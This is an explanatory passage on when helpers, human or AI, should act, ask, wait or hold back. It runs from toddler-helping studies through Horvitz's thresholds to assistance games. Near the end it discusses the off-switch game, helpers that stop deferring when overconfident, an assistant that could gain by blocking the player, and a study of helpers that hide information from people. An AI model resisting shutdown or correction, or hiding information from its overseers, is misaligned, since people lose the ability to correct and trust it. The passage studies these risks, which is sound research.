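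The children's pupils, which widen with arousal, were on average 11% wider afterwards when nobody had helped, but only 4% wider when either the child or someone else had. If the children had wanted credit for helping, they should have stayed aroused when someone else helped. They also can't have cared only about seeing the tower or the drawing finished, because their arousal was lower even though the adult never finished it after getting the object back. They may still have wanted to see the adult get the object.

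Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, reply that the simpler accounts fit these results equally well. A child who wanted to join in, or to see the task finished, would also be more excited while it was unfinished than after someone else had finished it. Pupils also widen with attention, surprise and mental effort, so a child who has just left an unresolved scene may have wider pupils from keeping it in mind.

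Hepach (2017), in *Prosocial Arousal in Children*, had already used later experiments to partly answer the objection that children may only want things back in order. One of these, *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), found that children's arousal rose when one adult responded to another's need in the wrong way, but not in a comparison where no one needed help. Children who only wanted things back in order should have reacted the same way to both.

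Pletti and colleagues' best evidence probably comes from the same study. When the children could help, twelve objects lay on the floor, and the adult needed only six of them. Children with wider pupils moved sooner, but the children's pupils were no wider when they went first for an object she needed than when they went first for one she didn't. They also kept picking things up after returning everything useful. This looks more like a game with the adult than an effort to meet her need.

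The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a third experiment. Two- and three-year-olds who believed they had spilled water on an adult's play area stayed physiologically aroused if someone else fetched the towel. Hepach takes this as a sign of guilt, since the children wanted to make amends themselves. Pletti and colleagues object that a child who cared only about the adult would have relaxed whoever cleaned up. On either reading, the children wanted something for themselves in this case, if only to be on good terms with the adult again.

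Other evidence suggests that social contact matters. Michael and Székely describe an experiment by Barragan and Dweck in which toddlers helped an adult more after rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing alongside her. Many helping experiments, including Paulus's, begin with such a warm-up game. But Michael and Székely also report that 18-month-olds helped just as often when the adult was out of the room. Warneken (2015), in *Precocious Prosociality*, adds that children under five don't seem to mind whether anyone is watching, and that they help other children as well as adults. Michael and Székely allow that a child may still feel part of a joint activity after the other person has stepped out. The social account could then explain these findings, but it would be very hard to test.

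In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023) followed 151 Israeli children from 18 to 36 months and compared those who helped at once with those who waited for a hint. At both ages, children who helped or shared without a hint also gave more help in the task. This suggests a stronger wish to help, although Paz and colleagues conclude that understanding also matters, since some children may need the hint to see what to do.

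The two sides disagree less about older children. Paulus accepts that genuine concern for others appears by the end of the second year, and cites his own finding that two-and-a-half-year-olds who could not help someone themselves got a parent to do it, while younger children did not. He doubts that pupil size is good evidence of concern, but mainly he doubts that concern explains what 18-month-olds do. Children that age are quick to help without being asked, but in his own experiment they were indifferent to whether the person needed help. These findings are compatible, because a toddler may respond quickly to seeing someone want something without considering whether that person could get it alone.

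A child's motive for helping would matter most when the help is unwelcome. A child who wanted company would join in anyway, and one who wanted to see a puzzle finished would finish it. Only a child who cared about the person would have a reason to stop. Michael and Székely point out that if toddlers help only because they like joint activity, they should be just as willing to help with a goal that is bad for the person, but they knew of no direct test of this prediction.

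### Children seldom have a reason to hold back

The main experiments cover three of the four combinations of need and wish for help.

| | Would welcome help | Would not welcome help |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help | The man who drops his marker; the adult who hasn't noticed the fallen can | Rarely tested |
| Does not need help | The adult with plenty of drumsticks | The man who throws his marker down |

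Young children are less likely to help when help isn't needed. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2013), in *One-year-olds warn others about negative action outcomes*, found that children of 12 and 18 months pointed out an unpleasant object hidden in an adult's way, but did so less often if she had seen someone put it there. Staying quiet then does her no harm, because she already knows about the object. Holding back is harder when someone will fail without help but would still prefer to go on alone, like the woman who bought the shelf to find out whether she could build it.

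The tasks also make the decision to help easy. A toddler can pick up a marker in a few seconds with little risk of making things worse. The goal is obvious, and the adult looks disappointed without the object and takes it when the child offers it. Warneken describes three-year-olds who gave an adult an intact cup when she had asked for one with a hole in it, but even they were choosing how to help, not whether to.

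Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior*, tested whether children still help when they lose something by doing so, but their experiment also comes closer to the missing case. They taught 45 four-year-olds to get sweets out of a puzzle box with the right tool. A woman who had supposedly never seen the box then came in, and the experimenter told her to see if she could get the sweets out. She poked at it with her fingers, glanced at the child and shrugged. Thirty-seven of the 45 children helped her on all three of her turns, and most did so even when it meant losing the sweets themselves. Those 37 took about five seconds to step in on her first turn and under three seconds on her last.

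Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the children may have hesitated because they weren't sure they were allowed to touch the box when it wasn't their turn, and that this doubt went away once they had touched it and nobody objected. The woman was pretending to struggle, so she had no wish to work the box out for herself, and a child who left her to try would have scored zero for helping.

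## Weighing acting, asking, waiting and doing nothing

The four-year-olds at the puzzle box stepped in within seconds, but the friend on the sofa has not yet acted. From the woman's behaviour, he put the chance that she would welcome help at 0.315. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the possible benefits and harms of each response. The best-known way to compare responses comes from software design. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, works out when a program should help a user who has not asked.

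### Four outcomes and a threshold

Horvitz starts with a program that can either act or not, and a user who either wants the service or doesn't. This gives four possible outcomes, and each has a value between 0 and 1. Plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the service, the expected values of acting and of not acting are both straight lines. The line for acting normally rises, because help does more good the more likely it is that the user wants it, and the line for not acting normally falls. They cross at the threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*. The program should act above p* and hold back below it. Setting the two values equal gives:

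p* = cost of intruding ÷ (cost of intruding + cost of failing to help)

Acting when the user doesn't want the service is intruding, and not acting when the user does want it is failing to help. The harm of each mistake is how much worse it is than the other choice would have been. If the two harms are equal, acting is better when the probability that the user wants the service is above 0.5. If intruding is three times as harmful as failing to help, the threshold is 0.75.

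The threshold for acting depends on the situation. In Horvitz's examples, it rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted interruption does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse. It also falls when the screen is bigger, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at.

The program can also ask. Asking someone who doesn't want the service usually does less harm than providing it, and asking someone who does want it is usually a little worse than just providing it. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can be the highest of the three in the middle of the range. When it is, two thresholds replace p*. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

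### LookOut and the Office Assistant

Horvitz illustrated the rule with LookOut, a research system that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule something. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

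Much of the design made wrong guesses less disruptive. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on long messages before opening the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. His paper doesn't report a trial of whether the thresholds left users better off, and Microsoft's page about the paper describes LookOut as an early exploration.

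An older project, Lumière, also used a threshold for unsolicited help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated what users needed and the probability that they would like help at that moment. If someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then paused, that probability could pass a threshold, and a small window of advice would appear. Users could move the threshold with a "volume control" in the window.

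Before building the prototype, the team had experts watch users' screens from another room and type advice to them. Users took the advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed the user's goal correctly and gave more of the same advice, so users can accept a suggestion that doesn't help them. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to use conditional phrasing, such as "if you are trying to do x".

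Lumière led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, the animated helper that many people remember as a paperclip. But according to Horvitz and colleagues, the product used neither the likelihood of need nor expected utility to decide when to offer help unasked, and users saw the results of the probability calculations only when they asked for help. It also kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only the most recent actions. According to Horvitz's project page, *Lumiere Project*, the Office team used a fairly simple set of rules to bring up unsolicited tips, and the researchers had worried that these would distract people. Annoyance at those tips is therefore not evidence against the expected-value rule, which did not control them.

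### Three responses to the shelf

LookOut could treat wanting to schedule a meeting as much the same as wanting help with it, because few people want the challenge of scheduling it themselves. The woman with the shelf may want the shelf without wanting help, so p has to be the probability that she wants help. The values below are invented, like those in the earlier table, but the columns now show whether she wants help, not whether she needs it. Asking means offering help and doing as she says.

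| | She wants help | She does not want help | Expected value | Value at p = 0.315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p | 0.315 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.15p | 0.747 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.711 |

Asking whether she wants help delays the help slightly if she does and breaks her train of thought if she doesn't. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.9 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.15p, or p ≈ 0.27. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.15p = p, or p ≈ 0.82. He should ask when p is between these thresholds, as it is here at 0.315.

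If he could only act or do nothing, the threshold for acting would be 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.56. When he can also ask, he asks instead of doing nothing between 0.27 and 0.56, and asks first instead of acting straight away between 0.56 and 0.82.

Now suppose she is concentrating so deeply that any question would make her lose her place. Asking is then worth only 0.6 if she wants help and 0.3 if she doesn't, or 0.3 + 0.3p on average. It is never the best choice, because even when p is about 0.56 and acting and doing nothing are equally good, asking is worth 0.47 and each of them is worth 0.56. He should therefore act when p is above about 0.56 and do nothing when it is lower, as it is at 0.315.

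He could be right to act even when a question would be too disruptive, because the example changes only the value of asking. But concentration would probably make unwanted action worse too. If the value of unwanted action fell from 0 to −0.3, the threshold for acting would rise to about 0.63.

### When it pays to wait

In these calculations, doing nothing means that the friend goes back to his book for good. He could also watch for another minute and then decide. Suppose first that watching is certain to reveal whether she wants help. If she doesn't, he has left her in peace, which is worth 0.9. If she does, he helps, but the delay has cost a fraction d of the help's value of 1. The value of waiting is therefore:

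p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × 0.9

If the probability that she wants help is 0.315, the value of waiting is 0.9315 − 0.315d, where d is the share of his help's value lost during the extra minute. This is more than the 0.747 for asking as long as d is below about 0.58, so he should keep watching even if the delay wasted half the value of his help. Waiting does better because it leaves her worse off only when she wants help, which is true in 315 cases out of 1,000, whereas an offer always has some downside for her.

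The more likely she is to welcome help, the less reason he has to delay. If p were 0.9, acting immediately would be worth 0.9 and waiting 0.99 − 0.9d, so he should wait only if the delay loses less than a tenth of the help's value. The loss can also rise suddenly, and d is close to 1 if she is about to force a screw through a glass panel.

Watching rarely settles the matter completely. Suppose that he looks for a sign, such as her returning to a position that has already failed, and that it appears in 80% of the cases where she wants help and 20% of those where she doesn't. In 1,000 moments like this one, he would see:

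| | She wants help | She does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 252 | 137 |
| The sign does not appear | 63 | 548 |

If the sign appears, p rises to 252 ÷ 389, or about 0.65, and asking is still the best response. If it doesn't, p falls to about 0.10 and he should do nothing. If the delay reduces the value of an offer to someone who wants help by d, watching and asking only if the sign appears is worth 0.822 − 0.252d. This beats asking immediately only if d is below about 0.30, roughly half the earlier limit. If the sign were equally likely in both columns, p would stay at 0.315 and he would ask anyway, so he would gain nothing by waiting.

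Whether to wait therefore depends on why he is unsure. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, make this argument about home assistants. An assistant that has often seen a user dim the lights in the same situation might dim them itself, but only suggest it in a new situation, even if it estimates the same probability that the user wants them dimmed. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant could wait for another reading. But if the user has no settled preference, more watching and more questions may not help, and the assistant could choose whatever is easiest to reverse. They have not tested this proposal with users, but the reasoning also applies to the shelf. If the woman hasn't decided whether she wants help, her friend can't yet find out what she wants.

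### Silence over time, and limits on what is allowed

Horvitz's three lines compare responses at a single moment. Tang and colleagues extend the comparison over time. In their 2026 model, the value of silence is what it brings now plus the value of making the best choice at the next moment, using whatever the helper has seen by then. The decision depends on one difference:

advantage of intervening = value of the best allowed intervention − value of silence

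The helper intervenes only if the advantage of speaking over silence is above zero, so he stays silent if the two are equal. Suppose that watching will reveal whether the woman wants help and that the delay carries a penalty of 0.2. Silence is then worth about 0.87 and an offer 0.75, so the advantage of speaking is about −0.12 and the friend stays silent. He repeats the comparison as he watches and speaks as soon as it favours speaking.

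Tang and colleagues count an action's value only if the person has verifiably authorised it and the probability of severe harm is below a set limit. They make permission a requirement rather than a deduction from the action's value, because a large enough benefit could outweigh a deduction. In the case of the screws in the woman's desk drawer, suppose the friend subtracts 0.1 for opening the drawer without permission. If he is 99% sure that she would be glad of the screws, opening it is worth 0.89 and asking 0.85, so he opens it. If permission is required, he can't open it however sure he is, but he can still ask whether he may, since asking may be allowed even when the action isn't.

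A hard limit can rule out actions the person would have been grateful for, and it works badly in an emergency, when there is no time to ask. Tang and colleagues leave out situations where a protocol requires the helper to step in, because silence is not a real option there, but someone still has to write those exceptions in advance.

Their model also gives conditions under which a simple threshold works. If the value of each response changes linearly with the probability of need, the best response can change only where two lines cross. If the responses can also be ordered by increasing slope, a rising probability moves the helper through them in that order and never back. The shelf example has the same structure, with p as the probability that help is wanted and slopes of −0.6 for doing nothing, 0.15 for asking and 1 for acting. The helper skips any response whose line is never the highest,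 as with asking when the woman was concentrating.

A fixed threshold on need alone is reliable only if the advantage of intervening grows with need and other factors stay the same or are properly averaged. For example, if the friend's help is poor, so that acting is worth only 0.6 when she wants help, the threshold between doing nothing and acting rises from 0.56 to 0.75. If his help is worth less than 0.3, he should not act even if he is certain that she wants it.

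Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, found a similar problem with struggling AI agents. Predicting failure is not enough if the intervention spoils too many successes. They ran the same tasks with and without interventions. With the model Qwen-3-8B on a question-answering test, intervening rescued 7 runs that would have failed and ruined 11 that would have succeeded. Another model, GLM, failed 85.3% of the time when left alone, above the 74% threshold they had calculated, and intervening either helped it or made no difference.

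Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, combine need with the chance that the user will accept help. Their program intervenes if:

probability of acceptance ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

The friend earlier put the chance that the woman is stuck at 0.7, and the chance that she would welcome help if she were at 0.5. With these numbers, if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.59 and he stays silent. If missed help is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.32 and he steps in.

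Fu and colleagues tested the program on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. A panel of AI models judged when help was appropriate. About 23% of the program's interventions were false alarms. That rose to 62.5% when the program treated need as certain and considered only whether the user would accept help. Fu and colleagues attribute the increase to users often accepting helpful suggestions that come at a bad time.

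The calculation also needs accurate probabilities. Fu and colleagues tested a model they had not trained to provide them. With this model, a plain threshold of 0.5 caught 92% of the moments that called for help and produced the fewest false alarms. A threshold based on both costs and need caught 72%, and one based on costs alone caught 39%. A helper with poor estimates may therefore do better with a crude rule than with a careful calculation.

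### Predicting what happens if nobody steps in

A helper needs some idea of what silence will lead to before comparing it with other responses. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *See, Foresee, Act*, built this kind of prediction into a shop assistant program. The program receives a few video frames of a customer who hasn't asked for anything. It can greet them, ask what they are looking for, give information, recommend a product or hold back. It describes what is visible and infers the customer's state of mind, then predicts what would happen next after each of the five responses, with benefits and risks, and compares them.

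In one example, a customer leans towards a display and looks from one part of it to another. Asking a question could clarify what they are comparing, at a mild risk of interrupting them. Holding back lets them explore on their own but leaves them uncertain. Asking is labelled as the best answer.

| What the program could use when choosing | Correct choices out of 509 |
|---|---|
| Forecasts for all five responses | 324 (63.65%) |
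| Forecasts for every response except holding back | 244 (47.94%) |
| No forecasts | 231 (45.38%) |
| All five forecasts, but no description of the visible evidence | 141 (27.70%) |

Every version of the program could choose to hold back. Removing only the forecast for holding back did almost as much damage as removing all five forecasts. This suggests that the program needs to work out what silence would achieve, as well as having it as an option. However, the missing forecast may have confused the program, or made holding back look worse because the other four responses had one.

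Two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on the same test (68.96% and 69.74%), so a separate forecasting stage isn't the only way to choose well. The test examples were synthetic, and the correct answers came from retail principles, AI-assisted labelling and review by sales experts, not from customers saying what they had wanted. The program did about as well on 418 staged scenes in real shops, at 63.16%, but sales experts had chosen those answers too. Zhang, Min and colleagues caution that a stronger apparent intention to buy does not mean the customer is better off. Their forecasts also cover only one step ahead, so they leave out the main advantage of waiting, the chance to choose again later with more evidence.

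### Invented values and implied values

The 0.7 and the 0.85 in the shelf calculation are guesses, so a critic could object that the result is one too. Varying the numbers shows which conclusions would survive a bad guess. The choice between asking and doing nothing is fragile. If an unwanted offer were worth 0.64 instead of 0.7, doing nothing would be the better choice at 0.315. The case against acting is much stronger, because unwanted help would have to be worth more than 0.63, instead of 0, before acting beat asking.

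Horvitz points out that a threshold set by hand, rather than calculated from values, still implies a set of values. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the same reasoning in medicine. It describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at his threshold are 1 to 4. Similarly, a designer who lets a program act only above 90% is implicitly treating an intrusion as nine times as bad as a failure to help.

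This reply shows that nobody can avoid the judgement, but not that anyone has made it well. A threshold reveals only the ratio between two harms, and many different sets of values would produce the same ratio. If the designer picked 90% because it sounded cautious, the threshold may not reveal even that. The designer also sets the ratio, although it is the user who gets interrupted. LookOut's settings and Lumière's volume control partly dealt with this by letting users choose. Researchers can also try to measure the harms. Where the ratio remains in dispute, they can report results for a range of thresholds, as *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* does for a decision about heart patients.

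In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) try to avoid using an explicit penalty for too much advice. In their model, an AI adviser is always right, but the person doesn't always follow its advice. Advice that prevents a mistake makes the person more likely to follow the next piece. Unneeded advice makes them less likely to, so too much of it can lead them to ignore advice they need later. In a simulation where the person was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones, an adviser that planned ahead produced 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice.

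The planning adviser gave no advice during familiar tasks, even though no one had set a penalty for interrupting. But Steyvers and Mayer had to assume how quickly people stop listening, and they have not yet tested this assumption on real people. They still had to define a good result, and they considered only whether the person's decisions were correct.

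## Assistance games: helping towards a goal the helper does not know

Steyvers and Mayer's adviser always knew the right answer, but the friend on the sofa doesn't know which shelf the panel is for. He may find out from the woman's next move. An assistance game is a mathematical model of the friend's situation, in which a person and a helper work towards the same goal and only the person knows what it is. Alan Fern and colleagues studied an early version. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that most later work uses.

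### The parts of the game

The game consists of:

- States, which are the ways the world can be, such as which panels she has already fixed.
- Two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the helper.
- A rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
- A reward, which is a number that both players receive at each step. It depends on the state, on their actions and on a hidden parameter, θ, which stands for what the person wants.
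- A prior, which gives the starting probabilities of the first state and of each possible θ. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ itself.
- A discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The best pair of strategies is the one that earns the players the highest expected total reward. The helper shares the person's reward without taking on the person's desires. If the person wants coffee in the morning, the robot's goal in this game is for the person to have coffee. A robot that copied the wishes it observed would want coffee for itself.

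As in inverse planning, the person's actions are evidence about θ because some moves make more sense for one goal than for another. But she also knows that the helper is trying to work out her goal, so she may choose a move partly to show him what it is. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were alone. But a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best first move is therefore to make one of each, which loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 from what the robot makes.

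Finding the best pair of strategies is hard, so researchers often fix a model of the person, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and every θ. The calculation can then treat her as part of the world, and only the helper has choices left to make. This leaves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the planner cannot see part of the state, in this case θ. At each step, the helper:

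1. updates its belief about θ from the person's last action, using Bayes' rule
2. works out how she would probably respond to each thing it could do, and what it would then believe
3. chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over all the steps to come

Asking and waiting can be among the helper's actions, so the planning itself accounts for the value of watching.

Even this simpler problem is difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed and drops the assumption that the person is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and must learn to work together. Its fast learning method eventually achieves at least about 63% of the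 best possible joint reward. The paper also proves that no fast method can guarantee more, unless two classes of computing problem that experts believe to be different are the same.

### An assistant that builds houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the player sees a blueprint of the house, but both the player and the assistant can place and break blocks. Each correct change adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

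They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house from a blueprint it could see. When the blueprint was hidden, the assistant contributed nothing, and a simulated player needed about 200 actions with or without it.

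Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the assistant's inactivity to its noisy reward, which depended partly on what the player did. Even a sensible guess about the house could turn out wrong and lose a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any, regardless of whether the player wanted to be left alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a separate incentive to place the right ones raised its share of the house to only 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain by stopping the player from building.

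Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network learns to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, averaging the reward over the possible houses. The search is based on AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. With the same simulated player, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

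Sixteen people then built a house once for practice and four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate people, and with an expert human player. Nobody told them which helper they had.

| Helper | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate people | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

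### Reading ambiguous moves in one round

AssistanceZero needs a lot of training. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) replace this training, for some games, with a short calculation that can interpret an ambiguous move.

In one example, a person and a robot each add one block to a tower of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1. The person puts her block at the side, which is correct for both shapes.

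A robot that uses ordinary goal inference expects people who want the wide shape always to start at the side, and people who want the tall shape to do so half the time. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely if she wants the wide shape. If the robot started with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape, seeing that block raises it only to one third, so the robot still puts its own block on top to build the tall shape. Starting on top would not have helped her, because the robot would have become certain that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one third, she cannot get it.

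Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons in four steps:

1. It imagines a person who builds as if she were alone.
2. It imagines a simple robot that expects such a person, and that usually gives the reply that looks best but sometimes gives the other.
3. It imagines a person who knows about the simple robot and chooses the move that will work out best with it.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if it came from the person in step 3.

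With a starting probability of 0.2 and a moderately error-prone simple robot, the person in step 3 can expect these rewards:

| | She starts at the side | She starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| She wants the tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each shape now has its own best first move. If the person starts with a side block, the robot can infer that they want the wide shape and add another block beside it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game if each goal has a different best signal and the person loses nothing by giving it. The proof does not cover games where two goals share the same best signal.

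Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in calculations, and real people may not mean their first move as a signal. Suppose that 80% of people want the tall shape and half of those start at the side without thinking about the robot. The new method would then build the wrong shape for 40% of people. Ordinary inference would always build the tall shape, which is wrong only for the 20% who want the wide one. They answer that their robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can learn to start on top next time, whereas no first move would make the ordinary robot build the wide shape.

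### Letting the person say no

A helper can also announce what it is about to do and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this situation in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Their argument also applies if the friend says, "I'll turn that round for you, all right?"

Let U be how much the action would benefit the person, where doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows U, but the helper has only probabilities for it. The helper's three choices have these expected values:

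- Acting is worth the expected value of U.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Deferring, which means proposing the action and waiting for an answer, is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so she gets U or 0, whichever is larger.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, as long as the person judges perfectly and consulting her has no drawbacks.

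Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 2 is the expected harm that her veto prevents.

Now suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring to her is then worth 2.4(1 − e) − 2e, or 2.4 − 4.4e. If we also subtract 1 for interrupting her, deferring is worth 1.4 − 4.4e.

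| Error rate | Acting | Deferring, if free | Deferring, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

If asking her doesn't lower the payoff, consulting her is better than acting as long as her error rate, e, is below about 0.45. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, e must be below about 0.23. Her veto is valuable only because it carries information about U. When e is 0.5, her decision is no more informative than a coin toss, and the value of consulting her, with no reduction for asking, is exactly halfway between the values of acting and doing nothing.

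Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is no worse than anyone else's.

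The helper's confidence also has to be justified. In the example, suppose it believes that the chance of +4 is 0.95 when it is really 0.6. It would value acting at 3.55 and consulting a perfect judge at 2.8, after subtracting 1 for consulting her, so it would act. In reality, acting is worth 0.4 and consulting her is worth 1.4. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. They also show that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may give different answers at different times. A helper could mistake this for poor judgement and stop consulting her when it shouldn't.

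### When the helper has the wrong model of the person

A helper that misunderstands how a person behaves will misread her actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the player. Two of the models, which assumed that players come close to maximising their reward, built houses much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. The assistants trained with these two models did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, even though the recordings of real players covered only 18 sessions by five people.

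Expecting too much or too little of the person can also make her goal harder to infer. In simulations for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot served people best when it expected them to be moderately reliable. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from what they did. If it expected perfection, it predicted the same path for many goals, so people had no way to show which goal they had.

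People also change their behaviour once they have help. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) describes a robot that helps its operator before it is sure of the goal, by moving in ways that suit all the likely goals. The researchers modelled users as not adapting to the help, but some did, giving only the smallest inputs needed to steer the robot to the right object. Users finished faster than with an older method that predicted the goal first, but some were dissatisfied. The researchers suggested learning a separate cost function for each user.

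*More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes an assistant that estimates the user's mistaken beliefs and mental limits as it goes along, and tries to limit the burden of its interventions. This approach should help with the kinds of error its designers anticipated, but the assistant could still misread someone whose mistakes have a different cause.

### Unknown goals and unwanted help

Everyone in the Minecraft study had a house to finish, and the reward counted only the blocks. An assistant that built the entire house would have earned the full reward, even if the player had been looking forward to building it. A critic could object that the game treats the person's goal as unknown but assumes she wants help with it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes a similar distinction for AI agents in general. Current agents mainly work out what to do and how to do it once they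 have a task. Ferreira uses the term "activation problem" for the prior question of whether to act at all, or to ask, monitor, defer or refrain.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that θ may include more than the finished product. For the woman with the shelf, it could specify both which shelf she is building and whether she wants to build it alone. The reward could then add points for a finished shelf and, if she wants no help, subtract points for each intrusion. The friend would have to form a belief about both, and he might hold back even if he were certain which shelf she was building.

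Designers have included such penalties in rewards for years. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) describes a system that prompts people through the steps of washing their hands. It earns 15 points when the person finishes and loses a little for each prompt, and the loss can vary between clients because some dislike certain questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for conversations, letting users set the penalty for having to read a question, write an answer or receive the wrong help.

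The reply shows that the framework can represent unwanted help, but someone still has to choose the numbers. In the handwashing system, raising the penalty for one prompt from 0.5 to 0.55 made the system do nothing in situations where it had been prompting. A designer who guesses the penalty could easily be wrong by more than 0.05.

The helper also needs evidence about whether the person wants help. If the woman would turn the panel the same way whether or not she wanted help, her friend would have to rely on his prior belief or interrupt her with an offer.

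### Helpers that gain by hiding information

In the games described so far, both players can see the state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of it and ask whether a helper that shares the person's reward would ever hide something from her. An action counts as interference if it leaves her with less information than another, otherwise equivalent action. They find three reasons a helper might interfere.

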